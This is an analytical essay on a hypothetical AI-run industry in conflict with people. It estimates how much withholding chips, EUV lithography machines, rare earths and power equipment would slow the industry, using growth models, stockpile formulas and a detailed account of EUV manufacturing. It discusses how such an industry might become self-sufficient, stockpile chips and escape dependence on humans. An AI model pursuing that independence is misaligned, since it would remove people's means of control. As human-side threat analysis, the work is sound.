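# Inputs an AI-run industry would still need from human suppliers, and what withholding them would do

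## What would an AI-run industry still have to get from people?

An AI-run industry would be a set of mines, factories, power plants and data centres directed by AI systems and staffed mostly by robots. No such industry exists. In the hypothetical scenario considered here, one exists, is growing, and has entered a conflict with people who still hold some of the goods it needs. The most important are advanced chips, the machines that make chips, rare earths (metals used in strong magnets), specialty metals, and power equipment such as turbines and transformers. If people refused to supply these goods, the harm to the industry would depend on how fast it was growing and how long it would need to make them itself.

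*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes one way such an industry could arise. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar guess could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers. Reproducing the robots takes a whole network of factories, including those that make parts for the machines used in other factories. Much later, very small machines might replace the factories. The conflict considered here falls early in the robot stage, when the network still needs some inputs from human suppliers.

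### Why doubling time matters

Doubling time is how long an industry takes to double its output or productive capital. It equals 0.69 divided by the continuous annual growth rate, so an industry growing at 0.69 a year doubles every year, and one growing at 0.35 doubles about every two years. Doubling time can decide a long war but hardly matters in a short one, which both sides fight with roughly what they already have. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

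Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-run industry starts with 1% of human output, and human output stays flat. The industry needs 6.6 doublings to catch up, which takes under seven years at one doubling a year and about thirteen at one every two years. If people withhold an input and this halts growth for two years, after which growth resumes at the old pace, the industry catches up two years later. If withholding the input instead permanently stretches the doubling time from one year to two, the industry catches up more than six years later. People could also try a production surge, a rapid but bounded rise in their own output like a wartime mobilisation. If they doubled their output, the industry would need one more doubling to catch up.

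Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that a robot workforce would initially double in about a year, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They use two rough methods. The first compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They think round-the-clock operation and better management by AI could cut that to a year or less. The second method, which they trust less, estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months. New factories cost more than rented floor space, and building them quickly costs even more, so they raise this estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year because cheap AI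 would replace paid human thinking.

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar estimate using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Binder computes the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests all its output. With present technology and allowances for construction delays, the doubling time is between 1.2 years and nine months, depending on how close plants come to running every hour of the week. Diverting part of the output to consumption lengthens those figures to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

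The estimates apply only to an industry that makes everything it needs. Binder states explicitly that the automated sector would take no inputs from the rest of the economy. An industry that still bought its chips from people could grow that fast only while chip deliveries kept doubling along with everything else.

### Closure, and the last few percent

Closure is the share of its parts and materials that an industry can make for itself. The idea goes back at least to a 1980 NASA summer study, whose proceedings were published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). The team sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that would copy itself on the Moon, and calculated how much lunar soil it would have to process to obtain every element in its parts. In all the cases the team considered, processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of useful output gave more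 than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory that needed only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that needed the 84 elements used in American industry. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

Earth's ores are much richer than Moon dust, so those ratios don't carry over, but an industry on Earth would probably face a similar problem. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) also found nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making electronic chips takes heavy, sophisticated equipment that would absorb much of a young industry's resources. In their plan, the lunar industry first imports whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then bare chips, and only after that builds lithography machines, which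 print the circuit patterns on chips.

Their model also showed a weakness in the vitamin strategy, which is that imports grow with the industry. For example, if the industry always buys in 5% of what it needs, five doublings in its size multiply those purchases by 32. Metzger and colleagues concluded that within a few decades even tiny chips would cost too much to launch. Freight on Earth is cheap, so the limit there would be how much suppliers could make and whether they chose to sell it.

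Weight is also a poor guide to how dependent an industry is on outside suppliers. A robot factory could produce 99% of its inputs by weight and still be unable to make working robots without its chip supplier. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, notes that imported subcomponents can remain decisive even when local material supplies most of the mass. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) proposes dividing the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of the parts it receives. Any received part containing a microprocessor lowers that score, because most of the difficult work was done before assembly began.

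### What a cut-off would stop

The goods worth withholding are chokepoint inputs, which are necessary for production, made by few suppliers, and slow to replace or substitute. Denial means withholding one by embargo, export control, blockade or destruction of the supply. Replacement time is how long the denied buyer then needs to make the good itself or redesign its products to do without it. Stockpiles shorten the resulting shortage. For example, if the replacement time is five years and the buyer has two years' supply, the shortage lasts three years.

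The effect of a shortage depends on how the good is used. Losing a consumable, which production uses up or builds into its product, stops current output. Helium, an unreactive gas that chip factories use, is a current example. The Iran war has cut off about 30% of the world's supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan looked badly exposed because nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China then restricted its own helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, read as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to pass quickly. In October the United States classed helium as a critical material because of its role in chipmaking (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium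 as a critical material for semiconductors*).

Yet Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were able to buy elsewhere. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports from customs data that by July the United States had become their leading source of helium and other noble gases. Losing one supplier of a consumable therefore doesn't necessarily mean losing the consumable. There is also some reason to doubt that helium has no substitute. Marketplace notes that other unreactive gases exist but would cost far more. That cost would deter a company with shareholders, but perhaps not an industry whose survival was at stake. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no replacement is possible.

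An industry that loses its supply of a capital good can maintain its current output but can't expand it. For example, the most advanced chips in volume production now depend on EUV lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. If the supply were cut off, a chip factory could keep using the machines it had but couldn't add more. Its output would stay flat, so the industry's stock of chips would grow by the same amount each year instead of doubling, and the shortfall would widen as the rest of the industry grew.

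Losing the supply of spare parts would instead cause gradual decay. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the AI and robotics journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. An industry that could no longer get such motors could take parts from broken robots to repair others, and outsiders would see little change for a while. But the fleet would shrink at the rate the motors wore out. Chips can also serve as spare parts, since the same model that expands a data centre can replace a failed chip.

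### How long the dependence might last

AI Impacts, a research group, argued that AI would keep depending on people, so an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. AI systems draw power from a grid that people run, and its countless parts break. The GPUs they run on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. AI Impacts allows that an AI might learn to do all this, but says it would have to practise to be sure, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one hiding its motives.

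One commenter complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial fixes. That seems right, and the sudden death of all humans is also a harsher test than an embargo. In the scenario here, the industry has had years of practice running mines and factories openly and with human consent. That makes the argument from detection much weaker but doesn't affect the argument from worn-out GPUs.

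The blogger dnhkng estimates in *The Silicon Leash* that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years. An EUV machine costs $180–380 million, and ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers to build it. A chip factory costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build, a rare-earth processing plant takes seven to ten, and qualifying a new chemical supplier takes two or three. ASML needed 17 years and over €6 billion to develop the EUV technology. Factory staff would also have to willingly share unwritten knowledge. But the estimate is more a judgement than a sum of these times. Most of the work could be done in parallel, and the 17 years were spent inventing technology that now exists, so the figure should be nearer ten years than twenty, unless acquiring the unwritten knowledge turns out to be the slowest part.

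People who expect the dependence to be short doubt that the industry would have to rebuild every part of today's supply chain, because it could use substitutes. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that EUV might be hard to scale up quickly but that chips from older, coarser processes would be very doable. Binder also doubts that chips would hold growth back, since they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding the sector. Another reader thought chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. The industry could also stockpile years of chips before relations broke down, or automate the suppliers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* names chip factories as the main difficulty for robots building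 robots, but still allows only about a year to overcome it.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems plus enough chips, robots, power plants and factories that the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The definition covers what has been deployed as well as what AI can do, so an AI able to run a power station doesn't meet it while people still run the stations. Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities, because AI companies could buy or build the slow parts of the supply chain.

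In the debate, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His reasons are mostly about robots. Sidewalk delivery robots looked ready to spread everywhere six years ago and haven't. Robot hands are clumsy, repairs are expensive, and even a good prototype would need 10 to 20 years to become hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines. He expects automation to take over 95–99% of many jobs and stall there, with people still doing the rest. Cotra replies that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and that the profits from running chip factories automatically would pay for training AI on the work. Lee accepts her guess that tens of millions of people now keep the current AI population going.

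Both forecasts count from the present, so neither measures how long an AI-run industry would take to replace what people supply. The scenario starts later, when robots can already run mines and factories. By then, most of Lee's reasons for delay are in the past, and the industry needs fewer goods from people. Among those goods, dnhkng identifies who holds chips, EUV machines and rare earths, and Binder gives Indonesia's share of nickel.

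| Input group | Main holders | Consumable or capital good |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | TSMC (Taiwan) and Samsung (South Korea) | Capital good; also a spare part when old chips fail |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands) for EUV | Capital good |
| Rare earths | China, with 60–70% of mining and 85–90% of processing | Consumable |
| Specialty metals | Differs by metal; Indonesia produces about 60% of nickel | Consumable |
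| Power equipment | Makers of turbines and transformers | Capital good |

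## How much does losing one input slow an industry that builds itself?

The method that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate shows why losing one input might slow growth very little or stop it completely.

The simplest case is an economy that makes a single good. Suppose a factory with $1 of buildings and machines produces $1 of the good a year, uses up 45 cents' worth as materials and loses 5 cents' worth to wear. If it reinvests the remaining 50 cents, its capital and output both grow by 50% a year.

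A real economy makes thousands of goods, and a surplus of one can't always replace a shortage of another. Nobody can build a steel mill out of haircuts. Binder therefore divides the economy into 398 sectors, using US government tables for 2017, and builds three large grids of numbers. Grid A holds the amount of each good that each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. Grid B holds the buildings and equipment the sector needs per dollar of annual output, and grid D holds the part of that capital that wears out each year. If x is the list of every sector's output, and people consume and export nothing, then

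x = Ax + Dx + rBx

The left side is what the sectors make, and the right side is where it goes: materials, replacements for worn-out capital, and the new capital needed to grow at the rate r. This is an eigenvalue problem, so the equation holds only for certain values of r, each with its own mix of sectors. One solution has every sector producing a positive amount, and its r is the Von Neumann growth rate.

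At that rate, construction makes up nearly 20% of output, compared with about 5% in today's economy, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1%. Binder also adds two sectors that the government tables lack. One makes robot bodies at $30,000 each, and the other runs data centres, where about half the capital is semiconductors. The two sectors together account for only 2% of output.

If labour were free and plants ran around the clock with realistic downtime (Binder's "emergency utilisation"), the economy would grow at 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computing lowers the rate to 0.79. Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels lower it to 0.70, and the time it takes to build and install things lowers it to 0.59. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week would raise the rate from 0.59 to 0.95.

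Those rates assume today's production methods. In the third part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate for the growth rate with different methods of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Growth is faster because the industry drops offices and other things that exist only for human workers, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returns to older methods that used more labour and less machinery.

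An economy would also need time to reach the fastest-growing mix of sectors. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change with 71 broader sectors, starting from the present US economy. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Power is the slowest of the important sectors, and its output first doubles after four to five years with plausible construction delays and saving rates. If half of output is saved and construction takes six months, power's first doubling takes 4.3 years and its second takes another 2.3.

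### Expensive inputs and missing inputs

Binder tests what happens when inputs become more expensive, and the effect is often small. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.75. Making computing and robots both ten times as expensive has a larger effect, cutting the rate to 0.46 and lengthening the doubling time from under eleven months to a year and a half. Binder later wrote that such an increase would have no significant effect on growth, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

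An appendix to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a general rule for small changes. The loss in growth equals the value of the extra materials and replacements needed each year, plus r times the value of any extra capital, all divided by the value of the whole capital stock. For example, if extra costs each year come to 1% of the value of the capital, a growth rate of 0.59 falls to 0.58. An input that makes up a tiny share of costs could therefore double in price with little effect on growth.

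Late delivery slows growth more, at least when everything is late. In Binder's tables, a two-year wait for all new structures lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. The faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory could have doubled in the meantime.

None of these tests simulates an embargo, because a buyer who pays ten times as much still gets the good. The first part of the series assumes that the economy makes everything itself, and the second keeps net exports fixed, so existing trade continues. The third part bases delays on how long a good takes to make and excludes waiting lists, so a power transformer counts as three months' work even though buyers now wait years for one. No published growth model appears to cover the case where outsiders refuse to sell one particular input.

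A simple model in the second part comes closest to answering this question. In it, the existing economy feeds goods to a new, fully automated sector. If the existing economy supplies 13% of its output each year, total output doubles in about five years. If it supplies only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve. Cutting general support by more than 99% therefore delays the doubling by around seven years. But the automated sector in this model can already make everything it needs, so the outside goods only help it start. We can infer little from the result about an industry that can make steel and robots but not chips.

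The data would also hide many chokepoints. The government publishes capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 sectors uses its broad industry's ratio of capital to output. The data average leading-edge chip factories with much simpler electronics plants, and EUV machines don't appear at all. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, but allows that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck.

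In the first two parts of the model, every sector follows a fixed recipe. If each car needs a certain number of chips, extra steel can't make up for a missing one. Holding the supply of a necessary good constant would stop balanced growth altogether once stocks ran out, however cheap the good was. The third part lets sectors substitute between labour and capital, but the materials in each recipe stay the same unless the whole method changes. In this model, then, an input looks indispensable when it disappears, even though a rise in its price seems to matter very little. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The model is limited in a similar way on embargoes, because it shows how fast the industry could grow if it never faced one.

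### What happens if one input stops growing

Real industries are rarely as rigid as those recipes. They redesign products, accept worse materials and move scarce parts to where they are most useful. Economists often describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [s·x⁻ⁿ + (1 − s)·k⁻ⁿ]^(−1/n), where n = (1 − σ)/σ

Here Y is output, x is the supply of the withheld input and k is the supply of everything else, each measured relative to its starting level. The withheld input's starting share of costs is s, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, a fixed x caps output at (1/s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), however large k becomes.

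The table shows the result if people let the industry keep its present supply of an input worth 1% of costs but sell it no more, while everything else grows. The calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Binder.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when everything else has doubled | Output when everything else has grown tenfold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
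| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people would barely notice the embargo working for several years. Suppose the industry was growing at a rate of 0.59 a year before the embargo, reinvests all its output and loses nothing to wear. It would grow fiftyfold in 6.6 years without the embargo and in 9.4 years with it.

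With an elasticity of 0.1, the industry would grow almost normally until it was about a quarter larger, then slow sharply and stop growing before its first doubling. With zero elasticity, it would stop growing at once. At an elasticity of exactly 1, its size would have no ceiling, and output would grow 99% as fast as the other inputs.

When an input is hard to replace, its share of costs has a fairly small effect on the ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.1, raising the share from 1% to 5% lowers the ceiling only from 1.7 to 1.4. Keeping the share at 1% and raising the elasticity to 0.5 lifts the ceiling from 1.7 to 100. Anyone choosing what to withhold should therefore give more weight to whether the buyer could do without the good than to how much the buyer spends on it.

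The example also assumes that the industry keeps its existing stock of the input, which suits a capital good but not a consumable. Once stocks of a consumable run out, x falls towards zero, and with any elasticity below 1, output does too.

### Why a small bill can hide an important input

Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, is a respectable reason for judging an input by its cost. It holds that in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to that industry's sales. Binder's rule for small changes has the same logic. On this view, a shortage of an input that makes up 1% of costs can do about 1% of the damage that a shortage of everything would do.

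The theorem applies only to small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended it to large ones and showed that their effect also depends on how easily buyers can substitute, how industries are linked and how freely resources can move between uses. In their simulations, bad shocks did more harm than the theorem predicts, and good shocks helped less.

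The approximation fails quickly for the 1% input. Suppose the elasticity is 0.1. If people cut the supply by a tenth, output falls by about 0.2%, compared with the 0.1% that the cost share would suggest. If they cut it by half, output falls by 18%, compared with 0.7%. The input was cheap because it was plentiful, and as it becomes scarce, its value rises until it makes up most of the economy's costs.

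An input's low share of total cost is good evidence that a modest price rise would do little harm, but it gives little evidence of how much harm an embargo would do. This weakens the argument that chips are too small a share of capital to hold back growth.

There are better arguments for expecting an industry to cope. Binder considers a case in which people must still do one task in every 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. Similarly, if suppliers withheld chips and only a twentieth of the industry's chips did work that nothing else could do, the industry could move chips from less important uses and keep growing for more than four doublings. This wouldn't help an industry that already used nearly all its chips for essential work, as a well-run one might.

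An industry that loses an input could also fall back on older technology. For the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compared American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and had a computer choose the cheapest for each good. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. Allowing old methods only for the goods that are easiest to compare, such as those measured in tons or kilowatt-hours, raised the growth rate from 0.88 a year to 1.12. That suggests an industry cut off from the latest mills or furnaces might not slow down at all.

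The comparison covers only 97 of the 398 sectors, though, and robots and computing always come from the 2017 economy, because no earlier economy could make them. Old methods could replace a lot of modern machinery, but not, in this exercise, the electronics that make those methods worth using again.

Elasticity also depends on how long the industry has to adapt. A factory that loses a part can do very little within days, but its designers might find another part within a year and redesign the product within five. An embargo could therefore do serious damage at first and less later. An AI-run industry might adapt faster than a human one because it could put a great deal of engineering effort into the problem, though it would still have to build and test whatever it designed.

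### Making the missing part

The industry's other option is to learn to make the input itself, which means increasing its closure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides closure into matter, energy and information. A factory must be able to shape every material it contains, generate enough of the right kinds of power, and control the whole process. If any material, power or control has to come from outside, the factory can copy itself only while someone supplies it.

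The NASA team that designed the self-copying lunar factory in 1980 set three tests for it. Engineers had to check first whether the factory could make every kind of part it contained, then whether it could make enough of them, and finally whether it could make them fast enough. An AI-run industry might pass the first test long before the third. With one working chip factory, it could make its own chips, but if that factory supplied a tenth of what the industry needed, growth would still depend on outside suppliers.

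Filling one gap can also open others. Suppose the factory can't make a certain bearing. The designers add a grinding machine, but the machine needs an abrasive, a motor and a sensor that the factory may not make either. They add equipment for those, check again, and continue until nothing is missing. Then they remove capacity that the factory doesn't need. The last few parts can therefore be disproportionately hard to add, since one small component may require a whole chain of new equipment. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later study of machines that could copy themselves on the Moon, calls near-complete closure the most critical issue because the factory has to make all its parts and all the tools that make those parts.

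Microchips are usually the first example of a "vitamin" because the equipment that makes them weighs so much more than they do. Freitas and Merkle also name ball bearings and precision instruments as possible vitamins. They estimate that a chipmaking machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. At one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips.

That ratio is a good reason to import chips, but it also makes relying on imports risky in a conflict. Chips are the easiest part to import but take the most machinery to replace, so an industry that has sensibly relied on importing them will be badly prepared when imports stop.

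Freitas and Merkle think complete closure is possible. They quote an argument that the factories of the United States together produced more factories, which proves that a large enough industrial system can copy itself. They also point to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, where work began in 1918. Ford brought in ore, coal and rubber from its own mines and plantations, made its own steel, glass and tyres, and turned out finished cars.

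Both examples show that one organisation or country can make a very wide range of goods, but neither quite settles the question for an AI-run industry. Making every part of a car is easier than making every part of the factory that builds it. The example of a whole country no longer holds for the most advanced chips, because no single country makes all the equipment they require. The world economy as a whole still makes everything it needs, so closure is physically possible, but the AI-run industry's opponents control some of the inputs it would need.

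Freitas and Merkle's argument about information is weaker. They cite computer viruses as proof that an artificial system can carry all the instructions it needs to copy itself, but a virus copies itself on a computer that someone else has built. An AI-run industry trying to replace a chip supplier might have excellent designs and still lack the unwritten knowledge of the supplier's engineers. It would have to rediscover that knowledge by experiment, and some experiments take weeks however clever the experimenter is.

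The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves much the same gap. Binder calculates a payback time for each sector, meaning how long its capital takes to produce enough of its own good to replace itself, including everything used indirectly. The payback time is about ten days for computing and more than a year and a half for electricity in an economy that runs on solar panels. By this measure, power would hold growth back far more than computing. But Binder adds that robots and chips need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and could limit growth more, in ways that are harder to calculate. The ten-day figure applies to an economy that already knows how to make chips and has every tool for doing so, and it leaves out the time needed to reach that point.

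### How long a stockpile lasts

An industry that expected an embargo would stockpile the input beforehand. The faster the industry grew, the sooner the stockpile would run out, because a stockpile that seems large today may meet little of the industry's demand after it has doubled in size a few times.

Suppose the industry holds a stock equal to m years of its present use, and its use grows at the continuous rate r. After s years it is using the input at eʳˢ times the present rate. Adding this up from the start of the embargo to time t gives total use of (eʳᵗ − 1)/r, measured in years of present use. The stock runs out when that total equals m, so

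t = ln(1 + rm)/r

With five years' stock and growth of 0.59 a year, rm is 2.95. The natural logarithm of 3.95 is 1.37, and dividing by 0.59 gives 2.3 years, so the stock lasts less than half as long as it appears to. The table applies the formula, which is a simple derivation and not a published result, to the growth rates already given. The slowest, 0.32, is Binder's illustration of an economy at emergency utilisation that consumes part of its output.

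| Stock, in years of present use | Lasts at 0.32 a year | Lasts at 0.59 a year | Lasts at 0.95 a year | Lasts at 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |

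Doubling an already large stockpile makes it last only about one industry doubling time longer, which is 1.2 years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. To get through a five-year replacement time without slowing down, an industry growing at that rate would need a stockpile equal to 31 years of present use. At 0.95 a year, it would need about 120 years' worth. Few suppliers could fill such an order, and any supplier that received one would probably ask about its purpose.

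The formula works for capital goods as well as consumables. For a capital good, "use" means the number of new units the industry installs each year, which also rises as the industry grows.

The industry could also make the stock last longer by growing more slowly. If it stopped growing, a stock that covers five years at the current rate of use would last all five, but the embargo would have halted growth on the first day. The industry would more likely save the input for the most important uses, above all building a replacement for it, and let everything else expand without it where possible. How much time that gains depends on how much of the input the replacement effort uses. A new chip factory needs computers to design its products and control its machines, but these may use only a small fraction of the chips the industry already has. If so, even a modest stockpile could support the replacement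 effort for years after it had become too small to support growth everywhere else.

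## Why are lithography machines and chip factories so hard to copy?

An AI-run industry that lost its supply of leading-edge chips could fully replace that supply only by building EUV machines and the factories that use them. People already do both, but even firms that can buy the machines from ASML need years to get a new factory working well.

### How an EUV machine works

Chipmakers build chips in layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon. For each layer they coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and project a pattern onto the coating. They then wash part of the coating away and etch or fill the uncovered areas. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5.

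Light of that wavelength is difficult to produce. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet three times in flight, as the chip analyst Dylan Patel explains in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off extreme ultraviolet light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the machine.

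Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors would absorb the light too, so its mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each pair about 7 nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. Even so, each mirror loses about 30% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, which is why the source has to be so powerful.

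On its way through the mirrors, the light reflects off a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer. The machine prints an area of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, moving the mask one way and the wafer the other, and repeats this dozens of times to cover the wafer. Patel puts the acceleration at about nine times gravity. Each layer must still line up with the ones below it to within about 3 nanometres, the width of about a dozen silicon atoms. Errors from different parts of the machine add up, so most individual movements have to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

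### Why ASML can't quickly make more

The machine has four main modules: the light source, the stage that moves the mask, the stage that moves the wafer, and the optics. ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source with lasers from the German firm Trumpf. ASML makes the mask stage in Connecticut. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optics. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on several planes and reassembles it. An engineer who works on AI at one of Samsung's American chip factories estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation.

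Zeiss's mirrors are one reason output is hard to raise. Patel estimates that the company makes roughly a thousand of them a year and probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them, all highly specialised. A small error in a mirror's curve or a flaw in its coating can ruin the image. ASML also can't get round a shortage of optics by building an older design. On its July earnings call, its finance chief said the company would stop building one older EUV model because it was running out of the Zeiss optics made for it (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

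Zeiss and Cymer each have long supply chains of their own. Patel says ASML has put the total at more than ten thousand suppliers, about twice dnhkng's figure, though Patel's count may include the suppliers' own suppliers. An industry trying to copy the machine would have to work out which of these firms made something it couldn't already make. Many probably sell ordinary parts, but the lack of one special coating or sensor could delay the whole machine.

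Chip equipment firms also expand slowly because they have lived through many booms and busts and are reluctant to build capacity that might later stand idle. According to Patel, AI companies know how many chips they want, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some suppliers further down the chain plan for half. Lack of money is a less likely explanation. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that one recent year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched what the five largest chip equipment companies had spent on research and capital in 25 years.

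An AI-run industry that owned the whole supply chain wouldn't have to persuade nervous suppliers to expand, so once it had working production lines, it could probably grow faster than ASML has. But it would still need people or robots that could polish the mirrors.

### How many machines the chips need

Patel works out how many EUV machines it takes to make enough AI chips for a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power. With Nvidia's Rubin generation, the data centre needs about 55,000 wafers made with a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 made with an older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. EUV machines print 20 of the roughly 70 layers on a 3-nanometre wafer, so those wafers need 1.1 million passes through an EUV machine. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies only four or five passes for each memory wafer.

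He assumes that a machine completes 75 passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes a year. Completing 2 million passes in a year would therefore take 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5. They would cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre they supply. Losing one machine would thus mean losing the chips for about $14 billion worth of data centres every year.

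The weakest number in this calculation is the 75 passes an hour. ASML (2026) said with its first-quarter results that its current machine could process 230 wafers an hour. At that speed, a gigawatt would need only about 1.1 machines. Part of the gap probably comes from older, slower machines, and from chipmakers exposing each wafer for longer than ASML assumes in its ratings. Patel doesn't explain his figure, but it fits better with how scarce chips are. He thinks chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. If they made only AI chips, they could make 70 to 85 gigawatts' worth a year at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, or well over 200 at 1.1. The United States is adding about 20 gigawatts of data centres this year, and it would be odd for AI chips to be displacing phone and PC chips if they used less than a tenth of the factories' capacity.

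In March, Patel expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 EUV machines a year to a little over 100 by the end of the decade. ASML has since announced faster growth. In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to increase its capacity for standard "low-NA" EUV machines by 30% in 2027, from about 65 machines in 2026, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. These figures exclude the newer "high-NA" machines, which print finer patterns and which chipmakers are only beginning to use in production. ASML plans the same increases for its immersion DUV machines, from about 130.

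| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's outlook with first-quarter results | ASML's plans, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 70 | At least 60 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | At least 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | No figure | No figure | About 110, under investigation |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | No figure | No figure |

Shipments that grow 30% a year double every 2.6 years. The machines are also getting faster. On the July call, ASML's finance chief said the machines shipped in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, according to Benzinga's transcript. Both percentages describe the machines ASML ships in a year, not the world's total chip output. If chipmakers had 275 EUV machines before this year's deliveries and scrapped none, ASML's plans would give them about 535 by the end of 2028. The total would nearly double in three years, growing by about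 25% a year.

These plans don't show how fast ASML could grow if it had to. In July its managers said that 85 machines reflected a balance between customer demand and what suppliers could deliver, and that they could reach 110 in their existing clean rooms. By October demand had passed that point. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase planned for 2028. It had also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If ASML kept raising output by 30% a year until 2030, it would make about 185 machines that year.

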